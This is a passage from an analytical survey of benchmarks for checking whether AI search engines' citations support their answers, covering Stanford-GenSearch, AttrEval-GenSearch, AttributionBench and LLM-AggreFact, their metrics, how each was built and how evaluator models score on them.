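In the third step, raters could also report that a page was behind a paywall, or that it both supported and refuted the sentence. One person rated each answer, except for a sample of 250 answers that three people rated. In that sample, pairs of raters agreed about a citation's support 82% of the time.

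### Citation recall and citation precision

The ratings produce two scores. Citation recall measures how much of the answer a reader could verify from its citations, and citation precision measures how many of the citations are any use:

citation recall = sentences that their citations fully support / sentences that need a citation

citation precision = (*F* + *P*) / *N*

*N* is the number of citations in the answer, and *F* is the number that fully support their sentence. *P* is the number that partly support their sentence, counted only when the sentence's citations fully support it together and none does so alone. Without *P*, an engine would lose points for combining two sources.

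Take an invented answer about the lighthouse, with four sentences and five citations, A to E:

| Sentence | Support from each cited page | Fully supported? |
|---|---|---|
| The lighthouse got electric light in 1931 and lost its keeper in the 1980s. | A partial, B partial | Yes, by A and B together |
| Visitors can climb the tower on Sundays. | C full, D none | Yes, by C |
| At 31 metres, it is the tallest lighthouse on the coast. | E partial (the height only) | No |
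| It is a favourite subject for photographers. | No citation | No |

All four sentences need a citation and two are fully supported, so recall is 2/4, or 50%. C counts towards *F*, and A and B count towards *P*. E does not count, because its sentence is still partly unsupported. Precision is therefore (1 + 2)/5, or 60%. Liu and colleagues also combine the two scores into citation F1, their harmonic mean, which is 0.55 here.

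Under the rule for *P*, adding a citation that helps the reader can lower precision. If the first sentence also cited a page that confirms both of its facts, A and B would no longer count, and precision would fall to (2 + 0)/6, or 33%.

Recall depends on where an engine places its citations, because a citation counts only for the sentence that contains it. An engine that cites one page at the end of each paragraph gets low recall, even if that page supports the whole paragraph. HAGRID's annotators would have joined the uncited sentences to the cited one.

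### Results for the four engines

| Engine | Recall | Precision | Citation F1 | Perceived usefulness (1 to 5) | Similarity to the source (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7 | 89.5 | 70.9 | 4.34 | 44.1 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6 | 72.0 | 69.8 | 4.48 | 30.0 |
| perplexity.ai | 68.7 | 72.7 | 70.6 | 4.56 | 22.3 |
| YouChat | 11.1 | 63.6 | 18.9 | 4.62 | 28.6 |
| Average | 51.5 | 74.5 | 57.6 | 4.50 | 31.3 |

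Average recall is 51.5% across all four engines, but 65.0% without YouChat, which often gave no citations. The other three have almost equal F1 scores, even though Bing Chat cited less completely than the other two but much more accurately.

The engine with the least accurate citations got the highest ratings for usefulness, and the one with the most accurate citations got the lowest. Liu and colleagues report a correlation of −0.96 between citation precision and perceived usefulness. They think this is because some engines copy sentences from the pages they cite, and a page supports a sentence copied from it whether or not the sentence answers the question. For example, when asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution.

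The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the four rows of the table are enough to reproduce it, so it rests on four data points. The usefulness ratings also differ by less than 0.3 on a five-point scale. Across the twelve groups of questions (seven of them from Natural Questions), the correlation between average precision and average usefulness is positive, at about 0.74, probably because questions with an easily found answer get replies that are both more useful and better cited. The data show that people who could not see the citations were satisfied with answers that had hardly any, but not that a helpful answer is likely to have worse citations than an unhelpful one from the same engine.

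### What an evaluator needs from Stanford-GenSearch

When a page gave full or partial support, raters copied out the shortest passage that justified their verdict. These passages are useful for checking whether an evaluator relies on the right part of a page, but they are a poor choice as the only evidence in a test, because pages that give no support have no such passage. Irrelevant citations would be excluded, and the only failures left would be partly supported claims.

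The alternative is the text of the whole page, which Liu and colleagues extracted from Chrome's reader mode. Reader mode can drop material that a rater saw, and the guidelines allowed raters to accept support from an image. Li and colleagues also point out that someone who has read the whole page may be influenced by parts missing from the excerpt an evaluator receives.

### AttrEval-GenSearch and its three labels

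AttrEval-GenSearch has 242 examples from New Bing, the same product as Bing Chat. Yue and colleagues wrote new questions in 12 subject areas, so that language models could not have seen them in training, and used recent facts where they could. They labelled the answers themselves.

| Label | Meaning | New Bing's claim | Cited page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributable | The page fully supports the claim | The Moon's temperature ranges from −298°F at night to 224°F by day | Gives the same range |
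| Extrapolatory | The page has too little information to confirm the claim | The highest average US petrol price in June 2022 was $6.34 a gallon, in California | Gives only the national average, $4.865 |
| Contradictory | The page conflicts with the claim | Germany's unemployment rate in 2020 was 4.31% | Gives 3.81% |

The printed annotation guidelines swap the definitions of "extrapolatory" and "contradictory", so they need correcting before reuse. The worked examples below the definitions are labeled correctly.

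The distinction matters to a reader because another source might confirm an extrapolatory claim, while a contradictory claim means that either the answer or the page is wrong. It was also difficult for evaluators in 2023. GPT-4 had an F1 of 87.3 on attributable claims and 89.6 on extrapolatory ones, but only 45.0 on contradictory ones. Models usually made the most harmful error, mistaking contradictory claims for attributable ones.

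Some labels are debatable. The page about the Moon limits its range to the equator and middle latitudes, but New Bing dropped that condition. Under AIS, a strict rater could call the claim misleading. In another example, New Bing gave the average salary of a software engineer at Amazon as $131,930, while the page gave $132,147. The label is "contradictory", though the figures differ by less than 0.2%. BEGIN's makers abandoned a similar distinction, while Yue and colleagues consider unclear cases very rare.

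The dataset is too small for fine comparisons. An evaluator that is 85% accurate on 242 examples has a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points, and each subject area has only about 20 examples. Yue and colleagues also warn that GPT-4's good results as an evaluator may be biased because GPT-4 powered New Bing.

### What the first cited sentence leaves out

Yue and colleagues kept only the first sentence that answers the question and has a reference. This made labelling quicker and produced a test in which the claim usually makes sense on its own and the evidence is short. In AttributionBench, the evidence averages 76 words for AttrEval-GenSearch and 465 for Stanford-GenSearch.

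Closing sentences lack support more often, so sampling only the first cited sentence overstates how well answers are supported. Suppose every answer has five sentences, and 85% of opening sentences and 60% of later ones have support. The true share of supported sentences is then 65%, but a dataset of opening sentences would show 85%.

The rule also excludes every uncited sentence, so AttrEval-GenSearch can't be used to calculate citation recall. In the example about German unemployment, New Bing later mentioned the effect of the pandemic without a citation, so that sentence has no label. An engine that cited its first sentence correctly and cited nothing after it would appear to cite perfectly.

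Each reference in a sentence becomes a separate example. If the lighthouse sentence, which needs both A and B, cited them together at its end, it would fail twice because neither supports it alone. The dataset is therefore suitable for testing whether an evaluator recognises contradictions in short, simple cases, but not for estimating how well New Bing cited.

### Testing a product from the outside

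Collecting answers from a finished product requires no cooperation from the company and captures everything a user gets, including bad search results and missing citations. But the researcher doesn't know which text the model was given. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026), a study of how brands appear in AI search, warns against treating displayed citations as a complete record of what an engine retrieved, since the pages it visits and the pages it cites can differ.

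In the unemployment example, New Bing gave a rate of 4.31%, up 1.17 points from 2019, while the cited page gives 3.81%, up 0.67 points. Both imply a 2019 rate of 3.14%, which would be unlikely if the model had invented its figures. It may have read the page before someone revised the 2020 estimate. The label is still correct for a user who follows the link, but it would be wrong to count the example as evidence that the model misreads its sources. LFQA keeps the documents on record, so a researcher could check there whether an answer matches what the model read.

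Some engines may also add citations after writing the answer. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) tested Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, on health questions. Overviews without citations met criteria written by doctors about as well as those with citations, possibly because the model answers mostly from memory, but the researchers could not test this explanation from outside the system.

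Many cited pages cannot be retrieved by a program, even soon after the answer appears. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) collected answers from ten models with web search and could retrieve only 58.3% of the URLs cited. The failures were concentrated on forums and question-and-answer sites, so the retrieved pages are not a random sample. The failure rate varies with the method and the sites, and was only about 15% in *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025).

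An engine's answer to the same question also varies from one run to the next. Sielinski (2026), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, repeated the same queries on Perplexity, SearchGPT and Gemini, in some cases every ten minutes. The engines cited different sources each time, although the pages hardly changed. Averaging over 1,450 questions smooths out much of this variation, but a single record in either dataset is one of many answers the engine could have given.

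Researchers can no longer repeat the 2023 study because Neeva closed its search engine later that year, Microsoft turned Bing Chat into Copilot, and the remaining products run on newer models.

### How far the 2023 scores describe current products

Recent audits still find many citations that do not support the text, but they differ from the Stanford study in almost every respect.

| Audit | Products | Questions | Judge | Citations or cited statements with support |
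|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, 2023 | Four search engines | Mixed | People | 74.5% |
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, August 2025 | Copilot, Perplexity, You.com | Debates and specialist topics | Language model | 40% to 68% |
| Seo and colleagues, 2026 | Ten models from five companies | Stack Exchange posts | Language model | 69.4% |
| Agnoli and colleagues, September 2026 | Google AI Overviews | Health | Trained classifier | 47.1% (56.7% after correction) |

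The 2025 audit is the closest to a follow-up, covering later versions of three of the four engines. In 2023, those three had citation precision between 63.6% and 89.5%, so citations appear to have become less accurate. But part of the drop could come from the harder questions, and the new measure gives no credit when two pages support a sentence only in combination. The judgments of support also came from a language model whose correlation with human labels was 0.62. Between 23% and 47% of relevant statements had no support from any page the engine listed, even counting pages it didn't cite, which makes this test more lenient than citation recall.

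Agnoli and colleagues did not calculate citation recall, but we can estimate it roughly from their counts. Of 24,060 statements, 12,175 had a citation that could be checked and 4,996 were factual statements without one. If 56.7% of the first group had support, recall was about 40%, leaving out 2,618 statements whose cited pages were partly unreadable. This is below the 2023 average of 51.5%, but it applies to long medical questions and to a different company's product.

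Differences in method can affect results more than any plausible change over three years. An earlier test of AI Overviews used the same classifier on other questions and found support for 67% of statements, compared with 47.1% for health. An audit by Xu and colleagues, included in the survey *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), found insufficient support for only about 11% of 98,020 claims. The audit also covered AI Overviews, but it used simpler questions and smaller claims, and a language model judged the claims.

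The 2023 percentages therefore can't be used to judge how well a particular product cites today or whether products have improved. But the differences between companies have persisted. Among the ten models that Seo and colleagues tested, the share of citations that misrepresented their source ranged from 12.3% to 44.9%, and models from the same company had similar results.

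## Choosing between the datasets by source and by length

The seven datasets differ in who asked the questions, which models answered them, where the evidence came from and how much text an evaluator has to read. Li and colleagues list these details, along with the average lengths of the claims and evidence, in the appendix to AttributionBench. The table here follows theirs and is ordered from the shortest claims to the longest.

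| Dataset | Questions | Responses | Evidence | Average claim | Average evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA | Google queries | PaLM, expanded into sentences by ChatGPT | Wikipedia | 16.3 | 139.5 |
| BEGIN | Turns from three collections of conversations | GPT2, T5, DoHA, CTRL-DIALOG | Wikipedia, Reddit, news articles | 17.3 | 181.2 |
| Stanford-GenSearch | Google queries, Reddit, WikiHow, debate topics, exam questions | Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai, YouChat | Web pages the engines cited | 25.1 | 465.2 |
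| LFQA | Reddit | WebGPT, GPT-3.5, Alpaca | Web excerpts collected by WebGPT or by people | 26.3 | 141.4 |
| ExpertQA | Specialists | GPT-4, BingChat | Google results, Sphere | 34.0 | 515.0 |
| AttrEval-GenSearch | The researchers | New Bing | Web pages New Bing cited | 34.3 | 76.3 |
| HAGRID | MIRACL's annotators | GPT-3.5 | Wikipedia | 35.3 | 148.8 |

The lengths are for the examples that Li and colleagues sampled and processed, which can differ a lot from the original data. Many of AttributedQA's answers were only a few words long before ChatGPT expanded them. LFQA's evidence was originally much longer. BEGIN's average of 181.2 combines very short and fairly long snippets, so few of its examples are near that length.

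### What the sources have in common

Some of the datasets take questions from the same sources. All of AttributedQA's questions and almost half of Stanford-GenSearch's come from Natural Questions, while all of LFQA's and about a fifth of Stanford-GenSearch's come from the Reddit forum ELI5. Testing an evaluator on both AttributedQA and Stanford-GenSearch therefore partly repeats the same kind of test. HAGRID and ExpertQA share no source of questions or evidence, so they make a more varied pair.

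The evidence in AttributedQA and HAGRID comes only from Wikipedia. Web evidence is less uniform. Malaviya and colleagues report that a search of the web corpus Sphere returned a blog comment for an ExpertQA question about breast cancer. Someone building an evaluator for a system that searches the open web should include at least one dataset with web evidence.

OpenAI's models wrote at least some of the responses in six of the seven datasets, counting Microsoft's chatbot, which ran on GPT-4, and ChatGPT rewrote the answers in the seventh. An evaluator that also comes from OpenAI may be judging text in a familiar style. None of the datasets tests how an evaluator handles text from Claude or any model released after 2023.

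### Words or tokens

The appendix gives no unit for the lengths. They could be words or tokens, and English text usually has about a third more tokens than words. Comparisons with the original datasets give conflicting answers:

- **BEGIN suggests words.** Each of its three collections contributed about a third of the replies, so the average snippet in the whole dataset has about 171 words, or very roughly 230 tokens. The figure in AttributionBench is 181.2.
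- **ExpertQA suggests tokens.** Its average answer has 152 tokens and 5.79 claims, or about 26 tokens per claim. The figure in AttributionBench is 34.0. If that were a count of words, the sampled claims would be much longer than the average claim in ExpertQA.

Sampling changed the mix of examples in both cases, so neither comparison shows whether the lengths are in words or tokens. The unit matters for evaluators that can accept only 512 tokens at once. ExpertQA's average evidence length of 515 would almost fit if measured in tokens, but 515 words would be nearly 700 tokens.

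Li and colleagues store the claim and its references in separate fields, so anyone with the released data can count the length of each. Counting with the evaluator's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, also shows how many examples exceed the evaluator's limit, which an average length does not show.

The appendix lists 148 test examples from Stanford-GenSearch, while the paper's main table lists 600. Only 600 fits the stated total of 1,610, so the average lengths may also come from an earlier, smaller sample.

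### Do evaluators score lower when the evidence is longer?

Li and colleagues observe that models without further training did better on datasets with short claims and evidence, and worse on those with long evidence. Their macro-F1 scores allow a rough check of this for GPT-4, which was prompted to explain its reasoning before giving a verdict, and T5-XXL-TRUE, the NLI model behind AutoAIS. Neither was trained on AttributionBench.

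| Dataset | Average evidence | GPT-4 with reasoning | T5-XXL-TRUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttrEval-GenSearch | 76.3 | 83.3 | 76.4 |
| AttributedQA | 139.5 | 82.2 | 85.2 |
| LFQA | 141.4 | 80.2 | 80.4 |
| HAGRID | 148.8 | 75.9 | 78.6 |
| BEGIN | 181.2 | 77.5 | 86.4 |
| Stanford-GenSearch | 465.2 | 71.7 | 68.5 |
| ExpertQA | 515.0 | 59.2 | 54.5 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree. Rank the datasets from shortest to longest evidence, and again from highest to lowest score. If *d* is the difference between a dataset's two ranks and *n* is the number of datasets, the agreement is

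1 − 6 × Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

For GPT-4, the two orderings are the same except that HAGRID and BEGIN swap places. The sum of *d*² is 2, so the agreement is 1 − 12/336, or 0.96. The second ranking runs from high scores to low, so the correlation between length and score is −0.96.

T5-XXL-TRUE scored best on BEGIN, which has the third-longest evidence, and third-worst on AttrEval-GenSearch, which has the shortest. Both datasets are therefore four places from where they would be if scores fell steadily as evidence got longer. The squared differences in rank sum to 32, and the rank correlation between evidence length and score is only −0.43.

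These two evaluators are the extremes. The paper reports results for eleven combinations of model and prompt without further training, and the correlations calculated from these results range from −0.43 to −0.96, with a median of −0.82. In ten of the eleven, ExpertQA has the lowest score and Stanford-GenSearch the second lowest. So most of these evaluators scored lower on the datasets with longer evidence.

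### Why this does not show that length is the cause

A correlation of −0.96 would rarely happen by chance, because only seven of the 5,040 ways to order seven datasets match the order of length this closely. The larger problem is that the datasets also differ in their sources, questions and labelling rules.

The datasets also form only two groups by average evidence length, with two above 450 and five below 200. Among the five with shorter evidence, the correlation is −0.9 for GPT-4 but +0.6 for T5-XXL-TRUE. Even the order of GPT-4's top three scores is uncertain, because they are within about three points of each other and each is based on only 162 to 230 examples, which gives margins of error of five or six points.

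Features other than length could lower scores on the two datasets with long evidence. Their raters could see text that an evaluator may not receive, and ExpertQA's specialists also relied on their own knowledge. Newer models can read far longer texts but score hardly any higher on ExpertQA.

HAGRID also gives reason to doubt that longer evidence explains the low scores. Li and colleagues name it and Stanford-GenSearch as examples of datasets with longer evidence, but HAGRID's average evidence length of 148.8 is lower than BEGIN's and only about seven more than LFQA's. HAGRID's rule that every citation must support the sentence could explain the low scores even if length has no effect. The paper also describes AttrEval-GenSearch as having short claims, although they are the second-longest of the seven datasets.

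BEGIN allows a fairer comparison because raters applied the same rules to replies from the same four kinds of model. Dziri and colleagues tested a small NLI model on the supported replies in each collection. Its F1 was 10 points lower for TopicalChat, which has the longest snippets, than for Wizard of Wikipedia, which has the shortest. In the two collections with long snippets, the similarity metrics also gave supported and unsupported replies almost the same scores. These results are better evidence that length matters, though the collections also differ in subject and style.

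A tester can isolate the effect of length by taking claims with short evidence, adding unrelated paragraphs from the same source, and running the evaluator on both versions. Since the claim and its label stay the same, any drop in the score comes from the added text. Someone has to check that the new paragraphs neither support nor contradict the claim.

### How length can cause errors

If the evidence is longer than an evaluator's input limit, the program may cut off the part that supports the claim. Li and colleagues cut the input for the open models at 2,048 tokens. Their prompt puts the evidence after the claim, so a cut at the end removes the last references first. ExpertQA's average evidence is well below that limit in either unit, so truncation can affect only unusually long examples.

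Malaviya and colleagues used the same NLI model with a limit of 512 tokens. When the evidence was longer, they scored each sentence separately and kept only the two that most strongly supported the claim. This avoids cutting off the end of the evidence, but a claim that needs three sentences will lose part of its support.

The NLI model rejected 62% of supported claims from ExpertQA when Malaviya and colleagues gave it two selected sentences, and about 55% when Li and colleagues gave it up to 2,048 tokens. The samples were different, but the similar rates suggest that something other than the amount of text caused most of the rejections.

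Sometimes the support for a claim is spread over a whole page, and Li and colleagues found that no short excerpt could then replace the page. In such cases the evidence is long because the claim is hard to check, so length would correlate with errors even if reading long text caused no difficulty.

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?*, tested scattered support more directly. They started from a knowledge graph, a database of facts that link one thing to another, such as a film to its director. They selected the facts needed to answer a question and had ChatGPT write these up as citations. To make examples with partial support, they deleted some of the facts. For contradictions, they replaced the answer with another of the same type. They could therefore create the labels automatically and control how the facts fit together:

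| Type of support | What the evaluator has to do | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Single | Find one citation that supports the answer | One source names the engineer who wired the lighthouse |
| Union | Collect independent facts from several citations | Two lighthouses are called Port Ellery, and a different source names the engineer of each |
| Intersection | Find an answer that meets several conditions | One source lists engineers who worked on lighthouses, and another lists engineers born in Leith |
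| Concatenation | Follow a chain of facts | One source names the engineer, and another gives the engineer's birthplace |

All 25 evaluators did worse on the more complex types. The GPT models had the most trouble with concatenation and intersection, while the open models had the most trouble with union. Evidence of the same length can therefore vary a lot in difficulty. But the citations are tidier than real web pages because ChatGPT wrote them from a list of facts.

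A long claim usually makes several assertions, and one unsupported detail is enough to make it fail. The sample record that Li and colleagues published with their data comes from AttrEval-GenSearch, and its question is whether Easter Island has twice as many horses as people. The "claim" is a whole answer of four sentences and 59 words. Its assertions include that the island has almost 3,000 horses and about 6,000 inhabitants, and that locals often claim to have more horses than people.

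The evidence is a 21-word sentence that puts the number of horses at about 6,000 and confirms that they outnumber people. Although the evidence is short, an evaluator has to compare several details with the claim. The correct label is "not attributable", but an evaluator could easily accept the claim because one part matches.

AttrEval-GenSearch has short evidence partly because Yue and colleagues paired each claim with a single reference, so even a demanding claim can have short evidence. This may be why T5-XXL-TRUE did poorly there, since an NLI model classifies a claim as supported only if the evidence supports every part of it.

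The types of error help to distinguish between these explanations. Truncation and missed support should lead an evaluator to reject claims that people accepted. Half of the examples from each dataset are supported, so the error rates for each class follow directly from the results that Li and colleagues report:

| Evaluator and dataset | Supported claims rejected | Unsupported claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
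| GPT-4 with reasoning, ExpertQA | 28% | 53% |
| GPT-4 with reasoning, Stanford-GenSearch | 17% | 39% |
| GPT-4 with reasoning, AttrEval-GenSearch | 17% | 16% |
| T5-XXL-TRUE, ExpertQA | 55% | 36% |
| T5-XXL-TRUE, Stanford-GenSearch | 31% | 32% |
| T5-XXL-TRUE, AttrEval-GenSearch | 41% | 5% |

On the two datasets with long evidence, GPT-4 mostly erred by accepting unsupported claims, so missing text cannot be its main problem. It may make this error because a longer text contains more passages that resemble a claim without quite supporting it. T5-XXL-TRUE rejected many supported claims from ExpertQA, as expected if the evidence was truncated or the support was scattered. But it also rejected 41% of the supported claims from AttrEval-GenSearch, where neither is likely.

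### Published sizes count different things

Comparisons of dataset size often mix questions, answers and claims. Hu and colleagues, for example, list the "samples" in several datasets in one column:

| Dataset | Listed size | What the number counts | Items with a support label |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAGRID | 2,638 | Questions | 1,911 answers |
| ExpertQA | 2,177 | Questions, each with one judged answer | About 12,600 claims |
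| AttrEval-GenSearch | 242 | Claims, each paired with one source | 242 |
| AttributionBench | 17,816 | Claims, each with its evidence | 17,816 |

ExpertQA has more than six times as many labels as HAGRID, even though this list shows HAGRID as the larger dataset. HAGRID's listed size is higher than its number of labels because Kamalloo and colleagues left many answers unlabeled. ExpertQA's listed size is far lower than its number of labels. AttributionBench alone includes 5,524 claims from ExpertQA, more than twice the dataset's listed size.

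The same column gives 11,037 for Stanford-GenSearch. Liu and colleagues sent 1,450 questions to four engines, which could produce at most 5,800 answers, so the figure must be a count of smaller units, such as sentences or citations.

For testing an evaluator, the number of labelled claims and how many of them are unsupported matter most. For testing a new search system, the number of questions matters, because the old labels do not apply to new answers. Claims from the same answer share a subject and a writer, so 12,600 claims from 2,177 answers provide less independent information than 12,600 claims from separate answers would.

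### Which dataset to use

A tester should first measure the claims and evidence that the evaluator will have to handle in practice. If a system cites single paragraphs, several of the datasets are a reasonable match. If the evaluator has to read whole reports of many thousands of words, none of them is typical, because even ExpertQA's evidence averages only 515. Among datasets of suitable length, the choice depends on the purpose:

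| Purpose | Dataset | How to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Test an evaluator on short factual answers | AttributedQA | Include the question, or use the full sentences from AttributionBench |
| Find out whether an evaluator only matches words | BEGIN | Report supported paraphrases and unsupported near-copies separately |
| Compare results on short and long evidence | BEGIN | Score the three collections separately |
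| Test an evaluator on sentences with several citations | HAGRID | Check each citation separately and require all of them to support the sentence |
| Find out whether an evaluator notices misread documents | LFQA | Use only the sentences that models wrote from documents |
| Test an evaluator on specialised claims or on support from several sources | ExpertQA | Supply all the sources together, and read the disagreements as well as the score |
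| Audit the full answers of a search engine | Stanford-GenSearch | Reuse the questions and rating rules, and collect new human labels |
| Test whether an evaluator can tell a contradiction from missing information | AttrEval-GenSearch | Use the original three labels, and ignore differences of a few points |

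## Combining the datasets into one yes-or-no test: AttributionBench

AttributionBench puts samples from all seven datasets into one format, so a tester does not have to pick a single dataset. Each of its 17,816 examples has a claim, its evidence and a label, either "attributable" or "not attributable". Li and colleagues released the data in February 2024. The conversion changed some of the datasets considerably, so a score on the ExpertQA part of AttributionBench, for example, is not interchangeable with a score on ExpertQA itself.

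### How the merging changes the data

Li and colleagues split the responses into claims. A claim is usually one sentence, but the one about horses on Easter Island has four, and HAGRID's claims may be whole answers. AttributionBench contains 1,088 examples from HAGRID, and half of that, 544, is close to the 538 answers that HAGRID's annotators judged unattributable. The sample may therefore consist of nearly all of those answers and an equal number of attributable ones. If HAGRID's claims are whole answers, an evaluator often has to check two sentences at once on HAGRID but only one on LFQA.

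Li and colleagues also joined the texts of all the sources a claim cites, which suits ExpertQA and LFQA but conflicts with HAGRID's citation rule.

ChatGPT expanded AttributedQA's short answers into sentences, but human annotators labeled the original answers. If ChatGPT added a detail to the answer about the first dinosaurs, such as the geological period, the cited paragraph might not support it, and the label would then be wrong for the new sentence.

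The datasets also had different labels. Li and colleagues counted only full support as "attributable" and converted everything else to "not attributable":

| Dataset | Becomes "attributable" | Becomes "not attributable" |
|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA, HAGRID | Attributable | Not attributable |
| LFQA | Supported | Partially supported, not supported |
| Stanford-GenSearch | Full support | Partial support, no support |
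| ExpertQA | Complete | Partial, incomplete |
| AttrEval-GenSearch | Attributable | Extrapolatory, contradictory |
| BEGIN | Fully attributable | Not attributable, and generic if the rule is taken literally |

Partial support therefore counts as failure. In LFQA, 6% of the sentences are partially supported and 35% are unsupported, so about one in seven failures in a random sample would be partially supported. The lighthouse claim that is supported except for its date gets the same label as a claim about the wrong lighthouse. Contradictions are also no longer labeled separately.

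Under the rule, a generic BEGIN reply like "Sorry, I'm not sure about that" becomes "not attributable", and an evaluator that treats it as harmless is marked wrong. Li and colleagues do not mention these replies when they describe the rule, and they may have dropped them before sampling. Only 218 of the BEGIN examples are unattributable, so a tester can look up those examples in the original dataset and remove any generic ones.

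Next, Li and colleagues sampled each dataset so that half of the claims are supported. This removes the natural proportions, which affect how far a user can trust a verdict. On the Stanford-GenSearch examples, GPT-4 with reasoning rejected 17% of the supported claims and accepted 39% of the unsupported ones. In the original data, about 73% of the claims are supported, going by the test set in *MiniCheck*. If GPT-4's error rates stayed the same, its verdicts would be right this often:

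| | Half of the claims supported | 73% supported |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted claims that are in fact supported | 68% | 85% |
| Rejected claims that are in fact unsupported | 78% | 57% |

At the natural proportions, more than four in ten of GPT-4's warnings would be false alarms, compared with about two in ten on the balanced sample.

Finally, Li and colleagues split four of the datasets into training, development and test sets, and kept the other three for testing only. They call the first group "in-distribution" and the second "out-of-distribution".

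| Dataset | Training | Development | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExpertQA | 4,442 | 470 | 612 |
| Stanford-GenSearch | 4,784 | 544 | 600 |
| AttributedQA | 2,000 | 74 | 230 |
| LFQA | 2,096 | 110 | 168 |
| BEGIN | – | – | 436 |
| HAGRID | – | – | 1,088 |
| AttrEval-GenSearch | – | – | 162 |
| Total | 13,322 | 1,198 | 3,296 |

The lower counts for Stanford-GenSearch in the paper's appendix (1,510, 68 and 148) do not fit these totals.

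Li and colleagues chose the groups by size and made sure that no question appeared in more than one group. Stanford-GenSearch shares question sources with both AttributedQA and LFQA, and all three are in the training group. Anyone who trains an evaluator on the data should check that no question is in both the training part of one dataset and the test part of another.

### What training achieved in 2024

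Li and colleagues tested eight models, ranging from a FLAN-T5 with 770 million parameters to GPT-3.5, before and after training on the 13,322 examples. Training raised macro-F1 by an average of 9.0 points on the four datasets that supplied the training examples and 4.6 points on the other three.

| Dataset | In the training data | Average gain | Best score before training | Best score after training |
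|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFQA | Yes | 15.6 | 80.4 | 90.5 |
| Stanford-GenSearch | Yes | 12.4 | 74.0 | 82.8 |
| ExpertQA | Yes | 6.4 | 60.4 | 61.8 |
| AttributedQA | Yes | 2.1 | 85.2 | 84.3 |
| BEGIN | No | 9.9 | 86.4 | 91.5 |
| AttrEval-GenSearch | No | 2.5 | 87.7 | 85.1 |
| HAGRID | No | 1.0 | 78.6 | 77.6 |

(For the last three datasets, the best scores leave out two small FLAN-T5 models, because the paper prints identical results for them before and after training. This looks like a copying error. The other six models gained 5.3 points on average on these datasets.)

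Training looks more useful when judged by average gains than by best scores, because weak models had more room to improve. Before training, the smallest FLAN-T5 rejected 96% of the supported claims from LFQA and had a macro-F1 of 37.2, worse than guessing. Training raised its macro-F1 to 83.3. Without that model, the average gain on LFQA would be about 11 points. On AttributedQA, AttrEval-GenSearch and HAGRID, the best model without training scored higher than any trained one.

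Training clearly helped on LFQA and Stanford-GenSearch, where even the best score rose by nine or ten points. It also helped on BEGIN, which was not in the training data. The three datasets come from quite different systems, so the models must have learned something more general than the style of one dataset. But two of the six models with usable figures did worse on HAGRID after training, perhaps because they had learned from ExpertQA and LFQA to accept support from any of the joined sources.

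On ExpertQA, no model scored above 61.8, although the dataset supplied a third of the training examples. For some models, training only changed the type of error. The 3-billion-parameter FLAN-T5 at first rejected 56% of the supported claims and accepted 32% of the unsupported ones. After training, it rejected 17% and accepted 68%, and its macro-F1 went from 55.6 to 54.9.

The trained models scored higher on the three unfamiliar datasets than on the familiar ones (GPT-3.5, for example, averaged 81.9 on the unfamiliar and 77.7 on the familiar). This does not mean that they handled unfamiliar data better, because ExpertQA lowers the familiar average and none of the unfamiliar datasets lowers the other average as much.

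### Extra context and different prompts

Li and colleagues tested whether GPT-3.5 judged claims against evidence better when it also saw the question, the full response or both, as human raters usually had. None of the additions helped, and some lowered the average score. The prompts told the model to judge only the claim, but when they included the question, it tended to rate how useful the answer was. It rejected claims that the evidence supported if they did not quite answer the question.

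*MiniCheck* describes another way to supply context. GPT-4 first rewrote each claim to make sense on its own, for example by replacing "it" with a name. This changed 57% of the claims from LFQA, 47% from ExpertQA and 35% from Stanford-GenSearch. With the rewritten claims, GPT-4's score as an evaluator rose by 3.3 points on LFQA and 0.9 on ExpertQA, but fell by 1.4 on Stanford-GenSearch. Its average over ten datasets did not change.

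In both experiments, the evidence was already about the right subject, so a model could often guess what a pronoun meant. An unclear claim would be a bigger problem when searching for new evidence. The models also date from 2023, and newer ones may be better at using a question without being distracted by it. It is easy to run an evaluator with and without the question and compare the results.

Li and colleagues also tried four prompts with GPT-3.5. The simplest asked for an explanation and a verdict. Another told the model to break the claim and evidence into parts. A stricter prompt added that every part needs direct and explicit support, and the longest also permitted some inference. Overall scores improved slightly at best. The changes mainly traded one kind of error for the other, since a stricter prompt makes a model reject more claims, both supported and unsupported.

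Checking each fact separately did not help much either. *MiniCheck* used a model to split each claim into its facts, typically two to four, and accepted the claim only if the evidence supported all of them. GPT-4's average rose by 0.3 points, at about twice the cost. Some small checking models improved and others got worse.

### LLM-AggreFact, a second collection

*MiniCheck* introduced LLM-AggreFact in April 2024 with ten datasets. The benchmark's maintainers later added an eleventh, RAGTruth, which pairs model-written texts with the documents they draw on (*A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*). Three of the eleven are also in AttributionBench: ExpertQA, LFQA and Stanford-GenSearch, which LLM-AggreFact calls ClaimVerify. Most of the others contain summaries (of news articles, interviews and council meetings), Wikipedia sentences with the pages they cite, or single facts taken from chatbot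 answers. LLM-AggreFact is therefore a broader test of whether a text follows from a document, with citations as only one part.

The label rule is the same as in AttributionBench, with partial support counted as failure. Most of the other choices differ:

| | AttributionBench | LLM-AggreFact |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 13,322 examples | None, only a development set and a test set |
| Unsupported claims | 50% in every dataset | 20% in ExpertQA, 27% in Stanford-GenSearch, 41% in LFQA |
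| Average evidence, ExpertQA | 515 | 506 |
| Average evidence, Stanford-GenSearch | 465 | 1,841 |
| Average evidence, LFQA | 141 | 380 |
| Score | Macro-F1 | Balanced accuracy |

The evidence lengths show that AttributionBench and LLM-AggreFact give an evaluator quite different texts under the same dataset name. For Stanford-GenSearch, LLM-AggreFact supplies about four times as much text, which is closer to the whole pages the raters saw. For LFQA, it supplies the full set of documents.

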